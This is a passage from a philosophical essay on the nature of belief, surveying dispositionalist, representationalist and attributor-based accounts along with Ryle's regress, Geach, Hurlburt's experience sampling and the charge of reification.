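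2. Replace each mental term with a variable. The result, *T(x, y)*, says that seeing dark clouds tends to cause *x*, that being soaked and cold tends to cause *y*, and that *x* and *y* together, but neither alone, tend to cause a person to take an umbrella.
3. Say that some states fit this description, and define each mental term by its place in it.

Cynthia then believes that it will rain if and only if

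$$\exists x\, \exists y\, [\,T(x, y) \text{ and Cynthia is in } x\,]$$

that is, if there are two states related as the theory requires and she is in the first of them. The right-hand side doesn't mention any belief or desire, so the charge of circularity fails. It fails, however, because the theory contains more than dispositions to behave. It also says what causes the states and how they affect one another. As Schwitzgebel explains, David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker brought in causes for just this reason, in the hope that the whole bundle of mental states could be characterised in non-mental terms. A representationalist can accept the definition too, and say that the states in question turn out to be sentences in the brain.

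For the definition to work, the theory must be rich enough that only one set of states fits it. It must also be broadly true, because if nothing in Cynthia is connected in the way the theory describes, the definition implies that she believes nothing. Another difficulty is that the toy version gives the belief about rain its own variable, and a theory can't have a separate variable for everything someone might believe. A realistic version would need general clauses, such as "a desire that Q and a belief that doing A would bring about Q tend to cause a person to do A". Such a clause uses the contents of beliefs and desires without explaining what makes one state a belief about rain and another a belief about beer.

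### Two mathematical truths

Stalnaker held that the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On this view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to divide the possible worlds into those with beer there and those without, and to act in a way that suits the first group.

Mathematical truths are a problem for this view because they are true in every possible world. The belief that 7 + 5 = 12 therefore has the same content as Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anyone who believes that 7 + 5 = 12 would also believe the theorem, although mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it. Stalnaker's definition of belief has the same consequence. On that definition, people believe the theorem if they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires in a world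 where the theorem and their other beliefs are true. Since the theorem rules out no worlds, adding it to their other beliefs makes no difference to which actions would satisfy their desires, and everyone who believes anything would believe all of mathematics.

Stalnaker accepted that there is only one necessarily true proposition, and he thought this followed from his whole conception of belief. If believing something is a matter of distinguishing between ways things might be in order to act, a proposition that rules nothing out makes no distinction. He therefore looked for another account of what mathematicians learn. He could say that before 1995 people didn't know whether the sentence "no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2" expresses a truth. Whether it does depends on what its words mean, so there are possible worlds in which the sentence is false.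 Someone who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 may well not know that this sentence expresses a truth.

Hartry Field objected that this only moves the problem. People did know what the sentence's words meant and how they fit together. The sentence is true in every world where its words have those meanings and fit together that way. So on Stalnaker's account, people should have known that it was true.

Stalnaker replied that a person can have several separate systems of belief, which guide her in different circumstances. Lewis gave the example that he once thought Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, but each pair fits some possible world, and different pairs might have guided him on different walks. Similarly, a mathematician might know what each part of a sentence means without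 having put this knowledge together, and a proof would help her do so.

This reply explains fairly well why calculation takes work, but less well what people share when they believe the same theorem. On this view, an Italian and an English mathematician would each have learned something about a sentence in their own language, yet they seem to share a belief, like Galileo and the English speaker.

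Dispositionalists who don't define content by possible worlds have an easier time. Someone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem is disposed to use it in proofs, to reject a supposed counterexample and to be astonished if a computer finds a real one. A child who can only add has none of these dispositions. But dispositionalists distinguish the two by adding inferences and feelings to the list of dispositions, and by relying on our own understanding of the theorem to decide which ones belong.

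### Beliefs and personality traits

Schwitzgebel uses a longer list of dispositions and gives up trying to define belief in other terms. A hot-tempered person has dispositions such as responding angrily to minor provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight, and getting frustrated quickly when thwarted. People associate these dispositions with each other, and Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. Having a hot temper is just matching the stereotype, and he thinks belief is much the same. Someone believes that P if her dispositions match the stereotype for believing that P closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context.

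The stereotype for a belief contains three kinds of disposition. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to do and say things, such as offering beer to a thirsty guest. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as saying silently to oneself that there is beer in the fridge. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter mental states that one can't fully describe by how they feel, as when someone draws a conclusion or acquires a new desire. Some dispositions combine these, such as a tendency to search anxiously when the beer seems to have run out. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. A person with all of them has the belief, a person with none doesn't, and many people are somewhere in between.

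These dispositions hold only other things being equal. When a gunman threatens to shoot Cynthia if she mentions the beer, we can't infer anything about what she believes from her silence. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates excused failures to show these dispositions from other failures, but he says we judge them by how far they would spread and how much they matter for the purpose at hand. Cynthia would go back to normal if the gunman left. But if she sincerely told a guest that there was no beer, with no threat and no misunderstanding, we would also expect her to buy more on the way home.

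On this view, a belief, like extraversion, can be real without being an item inside a person. The comparison also explains why someone can fit the stereotype for a belief more or less closely. But we have a limited number of words for traits and have learned from experience which tendencies go with each, whereas there is no limit to what someone might believe. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard. You have never met anyone who believes this, but you can say immediately how such a person would act. You work it out from what the sentence means and what people usually want and know. A trait like a hot temper has no content that could be true or false, so the comparison can't explain how we get from a belief's content to its stereotype.

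Gregory Owens shares much of this view but thinks that the separate stereotypes are a mistake. In *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (2014), he holds that the beliefs, desires and traits we ascribe to someone jointly describe her whole dispositional profile. The umbrella example supports this, since what a belief about rain leads to depends on everything else in the profile. Schwitzgebel can reply that his stereotypes already include conditions such as "if she wants a beer". He then avoids the counterexample, but concedes that we can apply one stereotype only with the help of others.

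This concession would defeat a behaviourist, but Schwitzgebel denies being one. A philosophical behaviourist thinks that only dispositions to behave matter for what someone believes, and usually hopes to replace talk of minds with talk of behaviour. Schwitzgebel gives feelings and silent thoughts a central place, which would allow a creature to believe things it could never act on. He also doesn't attempt the replacement, and agrees with Chisholm that it is impossible. He asks when we can say that a particular person believes a particular thing, and his answer mentions her other beliefs. This is legitimate, just as a doctor can explain when a patient has a fever by comparing his temperature with that of healthy people, without first defining health. But the account doesn't explain how a physical object comes to have beliefs at all.

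Ryle is a harder case, because he stressed behaviour and sometimes wrote as if it were all that mattered. But his skater on thin ice shudders and imagines disasters, and he accepted that people have tunes in their heads and silent conversations with themselves that nobody else can hear. He predicted that readers would call him a behaviourist anyway. Owens thinks the label did lasting damage, because philosophers concluded from the failure of behaviourism that dispositionalism had failed too.

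### Living in a recognisable pattern

All these definitions leave open who decides which dispositions belong together. For Schwitzgebel, the stereotype for a belief is what we are apt to associate with it. He notes that people's stereotypes differ a little, so a description of Cynthia might be accurate by your standards and not by someone else's. But he thinks this is only a difference in shorthand, since her dispositions are the same whoever describes her.

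In *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* (2018), Devin Sanchez Curry gives a much larger role to attributors, the people who ascribe beliefs. He holds that a person believes something if she lives in a pattern that some actual attributor identifies with taking the world to be some way. Living in a pattern means having certain tendencies to act, react, think and feel. Curry compares this to a basketball player who always dribbles three times before a free throw. The routine belongs to her as a player, not to her elbow or her muscle memory, although both contribute to it. Curry's niece, for example, believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. She confides in her mother, feels safe with her and freely confesses when she has done something wrong. None of this is remarkable by itself, but together it makes a pattern that Curry recognises.

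The pattern can differ from person to person. Another child might show the same belief by being rude to her mother without fearing the consequences. Curry thinks that beliefs come in personal styles, and that we often understand people we know well by using models fitted to them, where a stereotype would mislead us.

The niece can believe that her mother loves her unconditionally even if nobody notices. A pattern can count as a belief so long as it fits a model that somebody has, even if they never apply the model to her, just as food can be nutritious for an animal that never eats it. Her uncle can also be wrong about her, because his model determines which pattern counts as this belief, but not whether she fits it. If he says she has the belief but she secretly dreads every confession, he is wrong by his own standard.

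However, two attributors with different models can disagree about what she believes without either being wrong. Curry accepts this, and compares it to the view that an object's colour depends on who is looking. He also accepts that in a world with no attributors, animals might have had inner states that guided them, but not beliefs in the everyday sense. That is hard to accept, because an animal that hid from predators would have hidden in the same way whether or not any creature ever had a model of belief. It seems more natural to say that attributors discovered a pattern that was already there, even if they chose which patterns to name.

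Curry's definition is also open to a new form of the old charge of circularity, since taking the world to be some way sounds like another name for believing. He grants that the definition is circular in a reasonable sense, but thinks it is still informative because it implies that we have to study the people who attribute belief to find out what belief is. A worse threat is a regress. If the niece's belief depends on her uncle's belief about her, his belief seems to depend on a third person's belief about him, and so on. Curry stops the regress by saying that the niece's belief depends on her uncle's model of her, which is a structure in his mind and not itself a belief. He can say this because he has no objection to mental representations as such. But the model already has content, since it is a model of someone who takes her mother to love her, and Curry doesn't claim to explain where that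 content comes from.

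## What about the thoughts that occur to us at a particular moment?

Halfway through the film, at twenty to ten, it strikes Cynthia that there is beer in the fridge. She has believed this since the afternoon, so if the belief consists in dispositions, she already had them. The thought that struck her at twenty to ten was an event rather than a disposition. A longer piece of thinking, such as working out in one's head that 17 × 19 is 323, is also an event. It takes time, it has steps in a certain order, and a ringing phone can interrupt it.

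A dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel can say that Cynthia's thought manifests her belief, as breaking manifests fragility. But her thought is private, whereas we can watch a glass break. It is also true or false, and it may cause her to go to the kitchen. Together, these features make it very nearly what representationalists mean by a representation. Occurrent thoughts are therefore the hardest case for anyone who holds that thought in general, and not only standing belief, involves no inner items with content.

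### Ryle's regress

*The Concept of Mind* attacks what Ryle called the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, doing something intelligently is doing two things, first considering a suitable rule and then putting it into practice. A chef would have to recite his recipes to himself before he could cook by them. Ryle argued as follows:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier act of considering a rule guided it.
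2. People can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly. A man who sees someone drowning might call to mind a recipe, which would be a silly thing to consider just then.
3. So, by step 1, his considering the right rule is intelligent only if a still earlier act guided it, in which he considered how to choose a rule.
4. He could perform that act intelligently or stupidly too, so it needs another before it, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin.

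Since people do act intelligently, the supposition in step 1 is false. Applying a rule raises the same problem as choosing one. A soldier may accept every principle of the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz and still be a poor general, because he can't tell from the principles alone that this is the hill to take. A further principle about how to apply them would also have to be applied.

Ryle agreed that we often plan before we act, but he denied that planning is what makes an act intelligent, since people can also plan stupidly. When a clown trips on purpose, at the right moment and where the children can see him, the audience applauds his tripping rather than a second performance inside his head. His skill is a disposition, so it is not an event that anyone could observe or fail to observe.

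### What a machine can do without consulting a rule

As Tanney explains in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2009), Fodor replied in *The Language of Thought* by comparing the mind to a computer. Programmers write in one language, and the computer translates their program into its machine language. It doesn't need a third language to interpret the second, because engineers have built it so that each formula in the machine language corresponds directly to a physical operation. The computer follows its program, in the sense that the program is stored inside it and helps to cause what it does, but it merely acts in accordance with its machine language. Planets don't follow Kepler's laws in this sense, because no representation of those laws helps to move them.

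Fodor had made a similar point in a 1968 paper with a story about tying shoes. A little man in the head takes a book of instructions from his library and sets off a mechanism for each instruction. He can delegate parts of the job, for example to a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. Fodor said that the little man only stands in for mechanisms that psychologists couldn't yet describe. Daniel Dennett, reviewing Fodor's later book, agreed that this is how to stop the regress. Each little man employs others with simpler jobs, until the jobs are so simple that switches can do them.

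This is a good answer to the claim that stored rules must lead to a regress. Ryle's second step is true of people who consider rules, but a mechanism can retrieve a rule without doing so intelligently. The regress still rules out the view that an act is intelligent because someone intelligently consulted a rule beforehand. The answer also leaves open what makes a performance correct. A computer with a faulty arithmetic program acts perfectly in accordance with its machine language while giving wrong answers, and we need the rules of arithmetic to say that they are wrong.

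Tanney thinks the regress is a more serious problem than this. Fodor began with the plausible observation that people sometimes weigh up their options before acting. She argues that once he replaces this with a mechanism that doesn't weigh up anything, the observation no longer gives him any reason to believe in the mechanism. She compares him to a Martian anthropologist who takes a penny to his laboratory to find out what gives it its purchasing power, when that power comes from banks and markets rather than the metal.

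The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a penny doesn't carry out the purchase, whereas something inside Cynthia's skull does move her legs, and it's reasonable to ask how. But Tanney is right that Fodor's reply to Ryle is purely defensive. It shows only that inner rules are possible. The case that people have them must rest on something else, such as the arguments about systematicity and the experiments on inference.

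### Thinking as a way of doing something

The regress argument shows that much intelligent activity can go on without silent reflection, but it leaves open what silent reflection is. Bernard Williams, in the London Review of Books' *Ryle Remembered*, noted that *The Concept of Mind* gave no account of silent reflection and left little room for it. Ryle knew this, and he began working on thinking in earnest the year after the book came out. According to *A Peg for Some Thoughts*, he was still working on it twenty years later.

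His main idea was that "thinking" often works like an adverb. Nobody can just hurry, because hurrying is a way of doing something else, such as eating breakfast or going to the station. In the same way, a driver on an icy road or a guest in a delicate conversation may be thinking what she is doing, and her thinking is the way she drives or talks, not a second activity alongside it.

This doesn't seem to fit Rodin's statue *Le Penseur*, a man sitting with his chin on his hand. He isn't driving or talking, so it's unclear what he is doing thoughtfully. Ryle's answer starts from the difference between thin and thick descriptions, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's *Thick Description* later made famous. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to a friend. Their movements are the same, and we can distinguish them only by a thicker description,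 which mentions what the second boy is trying to do. But the second boy does nothing besides contract his eyelid, just as a statesman who signs a treaty may end a war although all he does is write his name.

On a thin description, Le Penseur may be muttering words to himself or, if he is a composer, humming notes, perhaps only in his imagination. On a thick description, he is trying out the words or notes to see whether they lead anywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle distinguished this from guiding oneself along a known route. A teacher who goes through a proof with students is guiding them, but someone looking for a new proof doesn't yet know which steps will turn out to be part of one.

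Ryle had good reason to say that words running through the head are not by themselves thinking. A feverish person can babble silently as well as aloud, and a schoolboy who does his sums on paper may think harder than one who does them in his head. The second boy's numbers are private, but Ryle thought this privacy was just a convenience, like writing in invisible ink.

Williams found Ryle's late papers unconvincing. Ryle's composer hums "experimentally, suspiciously, cancellingly", and Williams thought such lists of adverbs had taken the place of a theory. The approach also needs something for the adverbs to modify, and it isn't obvious that Le Penseur must hum or mutter while he thinks. Cynthia was watching a film when the beer came to mind, but the thought wasn't a way of watching the film. Ryle suggested in these papers that mental life also includes certain omissions, such as holding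 back a reply, in which a person counts as doing something by not acting. This might cover someone putting off a decision, but it doesn't help with a thought that arrives uninvited.

### Geach on acts of judgment

Peter Geach objected to Ryle more directly in a 1957 book about mental acts. He accepted that beliefs are dispositions of a certain sort, but argued that there are also acts of judgment, which happen at particular times. He considered it uncontroversial that such acts occur, and thought Ryle was wrong to treat reports of them as disguised statements about what a person would do in various circumstances.

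Suppose Cynthia and a guest are both sitting quietly in front of the film, and only she thinks of the beer. On the view Geach attributed to Ryle, the only difference between them might be that she would now behave differently if, say, someone offered to fetch drinks. Geach found this incredible. When two things behave differently in the same conditions, as magnetised and unmagnetised iron do, we look for an actual difference between them to explain it, and he saw no reason to treat people as an exception.

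A dispositionalist can accept that there is an actual difference in their brains, just as there is in the iron, and that dispositions begin and end at particular times. Perhaps all that happened at twenty to ten was that Cynthia became more inclined to get up. This explains why her thought occurred at a particular time, but it leaves out what it was like for her to have it. She might also have had the same thought while too comfortable to move.

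Ryle would have replied that acts of judgment are a philosopher's invention. In *The Concept of Mind* he mocked the idea by asking how many cognitive acts a person performs before breakfast. But Geach modelled judging on saying something only in part. He thought that a judgment has parts, which he called Ideas, and that the relations between them correspond to what is judged. Yet he thought it a mistake to ask which Idea comes first or how long the judgment lasts. If so, a judgment can be a real event even though nobody can time it or find words occurring one after another.

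Geach's objection succeeds against the view that all talk about thinking is really about dispositions to behave. But it doesn't apply to dispositionalism about standing belief, and it doesn't show that judgments are objects. A judgment can be a real event, as a handshake is, without being an object that is stored afterwards.

### Belief as a readiness to judge

If there are both judgments and standing beliefs, one might define standing beliefs by the judgments they lead to. In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) find the beginnings of this approach in David Hume. Hume used "belief" mainly for the episode of accepting an idea. He thought a certain feeling distinguishes accepting an idea from merely imagining it. A standing belief is then roughly a disposition to have such episodes. On this view, Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge because she is disposed to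 judge that there is when the question comes up.

This definition avoids the umbrella difficulty, because if Cynthia believes that it will rain, she will normally judge that it will, whether or not she wants to stay dry. Some visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon tremble although they are sure it is safe. On this definition, they believe that it is safe and are frightened anyway, which is plausible.

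But a man might sincerely judge, whenever he is asked, that the ice on the lake is thick, and yet always walk round it, keep his children off it, and be amazed when a skater comes back alive. The definition implies that he believes the ice is thick as firmly as the skater does, which is harder to accept. The definition also needs to separate recalling a belief from forming one. Many people who have never considered whether 17 × 19 is 323 would judge that it is after a minute's work, but they didn't believe it all along. And the definition relies on judgment without explaining how a momentary judgment comes to be about beer or rain. A representationalist could say that a judgment is an inner sentence in use, and then accept the whole definition.

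Crane and Farkas reject the assumption that each judgment has a matching standing belief behind it. In *Mental fact and mental fiction* they describe Maja, a doctor, whose friends ask whether she ever wants to leave the country. She remembers a touch of envy when she heard that they were leaving, and some idle browsing of job advertisements abroad, and realises that she wants to go. That train of thought was present to her, and she could hardly doubt that it was happening. Nobody is directly aware of a standing desire or belief. We infer that people have such states from what they do, say and feel, and Crane and Farkas conclude that standing states are less real than conscious episodes. (They think that when we ascribe a standing state, we use a simplified model of a much messier set of dispositions.)

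This almost reverses Ryle's priorities, and it has an advantage over Dennett's interpretationism. If having a belief depends on how an interpreter would describe you, and that description is another belief, then the interpreter seems to need an interpreter too, and so on. Crane and Farkas avoid this regress because they take interpreting to be a conscious episode that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

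The way we know about standing states is not a good reason to call them less real. We know about magnetism only from its effects, and it is as real as a headache. Crane and Farkas give a better reason when they argue that Maja's dispositions are messy and may not settle whether she wanted to leave before her friends asked. Being aware of a thought also doesn't tell us everything about it. They accept that we can be sure an experience is occurring and still wonder whether it is dread or elation. So Maja's certainty that she was thinking doesn't show whether she was thinking in words.

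### Asking people at random moments

The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades trying to find out what people's thoughts are like. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, people carry a beeper that goes off at random about half a dozen times a day. They note what they were experiencing at the last moment before each beep. Within a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them, asking what they experienced and trying not to suggest an answer. Participants repeat this over several days because most people's first descriptions are poor.

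In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt reported results from 30 students. The students described inner speech in 26% of the sampled moments, mental images in 34%, feelings in 26%, and attention to some sensation, such as the colour of a wall, in 22%. In 22% they described thinking something definite without words, images or other symbols, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. One woman, for example, was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, but she had no words for the friend, the car or the truck in mind, and no pictures of them. The percentages overlap because a single moment can contain several kinds of experience. Students differed greatly, with some reporting no inner speech and one reporting it in about three quarters of the samples.

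Schwitzgebel doubts that such reports are accurate. In their 2007 book, he and Hurlburt interviewed a young woman and argued over what she told them. Schwitzgebel worries that people describe their experience badly even while they are having it, and fill the gaps with theories and familiar comparisons. For example, many Americans in the 1950s said they dreamed in black and white. Few say so now, though films have probably changed more than dreams have. Hurlburt replies that asking about one recent moment is safer than asking people what their thinking is usually like, and that participants are often surprised by their own samples. Some had assumed they talked to themselves all day and found that they hardly did.

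There is a little evidence from brain scans that the reports track differences in the brain. In a 2016 study, Hurlburt and colleagues trained five people in the method and beeped them while they were in a scanner. Spontaneous inner speech went with more activity in a part of the brain that processes sound, while inner speech produced on instruction went with less. However, five people is a very small sample.

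Unsymbolized thinking is more doubtful than inner speech, because people who report it mostly describe what was missing. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has suggested that they may be quickly and unconsciously interpreting themselves. The woman waiting for her lift knew her situation, and when the beeper went off she may have inferred what she must have been wondering and mistaken the inference for something she had just experienced. It's hard to see how an interview could rule this out.

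If the reports are roughly right, people don't experience most of their waking life as a stream of sentences. The reports don't show that three quarters of thinking is wordless, because many of the moments without inner speech may have involved no thinking, only feeling an itch or seeing a wall. But the students who reported no inner speech could presumably still think, so thinking apparently doesn't require sentences that the thinker can hear in her head. The reports also raise a problem for Ryle's account of Le Penseur. If a person can wonder about a truck with no words, notes or pictures in mind, there may be nothing she is doing experimentally.

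None of this settles whether unconscious processing uses sentences. Fodor never claimed that anyone could hear the inner language, so his hypothesis is compatible with a student who reports no words. It would gain little support if everybody reported inner speech all day, because inner speech might be only a by-product of thinking, like the removable screen that Stich imagined inside his head. To find out what format the brain uses, psychologists must rely on indirect evidence, such as the experiments on inference and memory.

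## What is the charge of reification, and does it succeed?

Some philosophers think that anyone who looks for Cynthia's belief inside her head has misunderstood what we say about her when we say that she believes something. This is the charge of reification. These philosophers would deny that any symbol in the brain is a belief, even if psychologists proved that the brain uses sentence-like symbols. Floyd (2017) defends the charge at book length in *The Non-Reificatory Approach to Belief*. He compares reifying a belief to treating an object's centre of gravity as a further object. A waiter who balances a plate on one finger has to find its centre of gravity, but that is only a location in the plate.

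Critics of reification argue in different ways, but one can reconstruct the charge roughly as follows:

1. When we say that Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge, we describe Cynthia as a whole. We say something about what she is apt to do, think and feel.
2. Such a description can be true although nothing inside her corresponds to it. She can be in debt without containing a debt.
3. Philosophers posit an inner item to match the description because of how we word it and use it. We have the noun "belief", we put a sentence after "that", and we say that people do things because of what they believe.
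4. None of these features of our talk is evidence of an inner item.
5. So philosophers who identify her belief with an inner item treat a description of a person as if it were a thing inside the person.

Someone who accepts this argument needn't be an eliminativist, because she can still say that people have beliefs, just as people really are in debt. But step 3 weakens the argument, because it is a claim about philosophers' motives and leaves out the arguments about systematicity and the experiments on inference. If there is independent evidence of inner items, it doesn't matter that grammar provides none. To show that beliefs *couldn't* be inner items, a critic would have to strengthen step 1 to say that a report of belief describes only what Cynthia is apt to do, think and feel, which representationalists deny.

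People use the word "reification" for several mistakes that are easy to confuse, though someone can make one without making the others. A philosopher might infer that a thing exists because there is a noun for it, or ascribe to a part of a person what is true only of the whole person. She might also confuse a way of describing something with the thing described, or split a continuous condition into separate items.

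### From a noun to a thing

English speakers freely turn verbs into nouns. Someone who limps has a limp, but a surgeon who opens the leg will find at most the limp's cause. In *The story of the ghost in the machine*, Toon mentions Derek Melser's suggestion that "the mind" is itself a noun made from the old-fashioned verb "to mind".

Ryle called the general kind of error a category mistake. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and then asks where the university is. He takes it to be another building, when it is the way everything he has seen is organised. In another example, a child watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and asks when the division is coming. Both are right to think that the thing they ask about exists.

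Ryle's official target was Descartes, who thought that the mind was a non-physical substance. But as Toon points out, Ryle objected less to the mind being non-physical than to its being hidden inside us, so many of his criticisms also apply to philosophers who put the mind in the brain. We know what other people believe without looking inside their skulls.

The Oxford example is not a very good guide to this case. It works because the visitor has already seen everything that makes up the university. Someone who has watched Cynthia all evening hasn't seen everything that makes her behave as she does, and it isn't silly to look for the rest. The question is whether what he finds should be called a belief.

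Some representationalists did rely partly on grammar. Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, quotes Fodor's 1978 remark that "believes" looks like a word for a relation between a thinker and a proposition, and that it would be nice if a theory of belief could preserve this appearance. Crane doubts that there is anything to preserve. If saying that Cynthia is related to a proposition is just another way of saying that she believes it, it adds no further fact to explain. But Fodor's main arguments concern which thoughts people can have and which inferences they draw, so they would be just as strong if English had the verb "believe" but no noun "belief".

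### From the person to her brain

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that many neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes). They held that thoughts, perceptions and feelings belong to human beings, and that it makes no sense to ascribe them to parts of human beings, such as brains. In their view, "her brain believes that it is raining" is senseless rather than false. They were following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who said that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can be called conscious or unconscious, sighted or blind.

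Crane's reply begins with an example from neuroscience. Turning a picture of a domino upside down makes its bumps look like hollows and its hollows look like bumps. Chris Frith explains this by saying that the brain uses a simple built-in rule to decide which it is looking at. Since light normally comes from above, a hollow is dark at the top and a bump is dark at the bottom. Bennett and Hacker would say that brains don't use rules or decide anything. Crane finds it hard to see how so many competent speakers who know the facts could fall into such a simple fallacy, and why they refuse to admit it when someone points it out.

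There is no general rule against ascribing the same property to a whole and its parts, since both can be heavy or grey. So the fallacy would have to depend on something special about mental words. But people often extend words beyond their original uses. If a child asks whether people can fly, we might say no, and later tell a friend that we are flying to Turin. Crane thinks "fly" doesn't have two meanings here, and that we can extend "represents" in a similar way.

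Crane then says what the extended use might mean. A neuroscientist wants to explain why the brain goes from one state to another. She pairs these states with contents because the changes between them resemble the steps of an inference. In this case, the inference goes from the rule about shading and the pattern in the picture to the conclusion that this part is a hollow. She needn't suppose that any words are written in the brain. But this way of describing the brain isn't always right. A real inference ought to respond to new information, yet the domino still looks wrong to someone who knows that the picture is upside down. Crane accepts that such cases are open to dispute, and claims only that the dispute makes sense.

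Bennett and Hacker could reply that a word loses some of its meaning when it is extended. Someone who flies to Turin hasn't learned to do what birds do, and a brain that "decides" in Frith's sense hasn't considered any alternatives. Daniel Dennett accepts this. He would ascribe to parts of the brain only a weaker sort of belief, like that of a small child who sort of believes that her father is a doctor without quite knowing what a doctor is. He thinks such ascriptions help to explain how a whole believer can be made of parts that aren't believers. A scientist who uses a word in this way makes a mistake only if she forgets that she has weakened its meaning.

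A representationalist can explain a person's belief by what is in her brain without saying that the brain itself believes anything. For example, she can say that Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge, and that Cynthia believes this because her brain contains a certain representation.

Lynne Rudder Baker objected even to this more careful view. In *Explaining Attitudes* (1995), she attacked what she called the Standard View, that beliefs, if there are any, are constituted by brain states. Fodor and Dretske accept this view. Eliminativists such as Churchland accept it too, but conclude that there are no beliefs. Baker thought philosophers had wrongly assumed that they must choose between brain states and immaterial souls. On her own view, which she called Practical Realism, a belief is a state of a whole person, like a state of health, and what someone believes depends on what they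 would do, say and think in various circumstances.

Even if belief is a state of the whole person, as good health is, having a belief might still consist in having something in the brain. Malaria is also a condition of a whole person, and people once recognised it by its recurring fevers. In 1880 Alphonse Laveran found a parasite in patients' blood, and doctors now say that someone with the same fevers but no parasite has some other disease. Baker needs to show that belief is more like good health, which isn't an item inside anyone, than like malaria.

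### The sentence we use and the state we describe

Alfred North Whitehead introduced the phrase "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" in 1925 for mistaking an abstraction for something concrete. He thought physicists had done this when they took the world to really consist of tiny bits of matter, each at a single place at a single instant, although they had reached this idea by leaving most things out. Ryle gives the more everyday example of a man who thinks the Average Taxpayer is a fellow citizen. The man will be puzzled that he never meets the Taxpayer, and may conclude that the Taxpayer is a sort of ghost.

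The sentence "there is beer in the fridge" might be an abstraction of this kind. We use it to say how Cynthia takes things to be, and Crane compares this to the way a biologist uses equations to describe a population. Nobody expects to find the equations in the animals. A philosopher who assumes that a sentence must be written inside Cynthia because it describes her well is making the mistake Whitehead described.

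But scientists sometimes find that part of a description does match part of the thing. Watson and Crick's model of DNA had two spirals, as the molecule does, and a stand, which the molecule lacks. Only evidence can show which features of a model match the thing it represents, and the experiments on inference and memory are evidence of that kind.

Toon thinks that no such evidence could vindicate inner sentences in the ordinary sense. Our everyday notion of representation comes from speech, writing and maps, which get their meaning from social conventions, and there are no such conventions inside the head. He concludes that talk of inner representations makes little sense literally, although it may be useful, as talk of massless springs is in physics. He allows that philosophers might devise a new notion of representation that doesn't depend on convention. Dretske attempts this in his account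 of the bacteria and their magnets. Such attempts may not succeed for thoughts about beer, but they are intelligible, so the charge that inner representations are nonsense is too strong.

### Beliefs and genes

Representationalists reject the charge of reification and think we should judge their proposal about beliefs by how much it explains, not by the grammar of the word "belief". Genetics offers a parallel. In 1866 Gregor Mendel explained the regular proportions of tall and short pea plants by supposing that the plants passed on hidden factors. Wilhelm Johannsen named these factors "genes" in 1909, when nobody knew what they were made of, and biologists later found them in DNA. A critic who accused the geneticists of 1910 of turning a statistical pattern into a thing would have been wrong, and couldn't have proved the charge by studying the grammar of the word "gene".

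This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that grammar alone refutes representationalism. But the history of genetics also supports the critic. A pea plant is tall if it reaches a certain height, whatever its cells contain, and a plant with the gene for tallness may stay short if it gets too little water. So biologists didn't discover that being tall *is* having a gene, and Johannsen introduced separate terms for hereditary make-up and visible traits. Even if inner representations are as real as genes, "belief" could still refer to a trait rather than to a representation.

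The critic can add that the hypothesis owes much of its appeal to ordinary talk. Johannsen made up the word "gene" for a hidden cause, whereas people had talked about beliefs for centuries before anyone proposed that they were inner representations. Representationalists often say they are only explaining how beliefs could cause actions, as everybody accepts they do. If ordinary people never thought of beliefs as hidden causes, representationalists can't claim the support of ordinary talk, and their case has to rest on experiments.

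Floyd (2016), in *Mind, state, and metaphor*, argues that the modern idea of a mental state has a fairly recent source. After Ryle, he says, philosophers had little sympathy for the idea that mental properties are inner states that cause behaviour. The idea seems to have returned when Hilary Putnam compared the mind to a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose next move depends on its current state and the symbol it is reading. The comparison was a strange basis for believing in inner items, since such a machine is in only one state at a time, and that state belongs to the whole machine. The idea could still be true, even if this comparison was a poor reason to adopt it.

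### "Because she believed it"

We say that Cynthia went to the kitchen because she believed that there was beer in the fridge. Baker's chapter *Belief without reification* (1995) identifies such explanations as a central motive for the Standard View. Philosophers thought that a belief couldn't explain a movement of Cynthia's legs unless it was something in her brain. Baker replied that their conception of causal explanation was too narrow. Von Eckardt and Poland's *In Defense of the Standard View* (2000) answered that the argument from causal explanation can be defended.

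The word "because" is compatible with both views. Ryle pointed out that we can say a glass broke because a stone hit it, and also that it broke because it was brittle. The stone hitting the glass was an event that made it break. The brittleness was neither another event nor an object in the glass, but the explanation is still correct, and it is informative to someone who thought the glass was unbreakable. Ryle thought explanations by belief are of this second kind. The example doesn't prove him right, because Armstrong could reply that the brittleness just is the glass's molecular structure.

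Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the comparison with the glass leaves out the difference between having a reason and acting for it. Suppose Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge and that her phone is on the kitchen counter. Either belief would make sense of a trip to the kitchen, but this time she goes for the beer. Davidson asked what makes it true that she went for that reason, and thought the only satisfactory answer was that this reason, and not the other, caused her to go.

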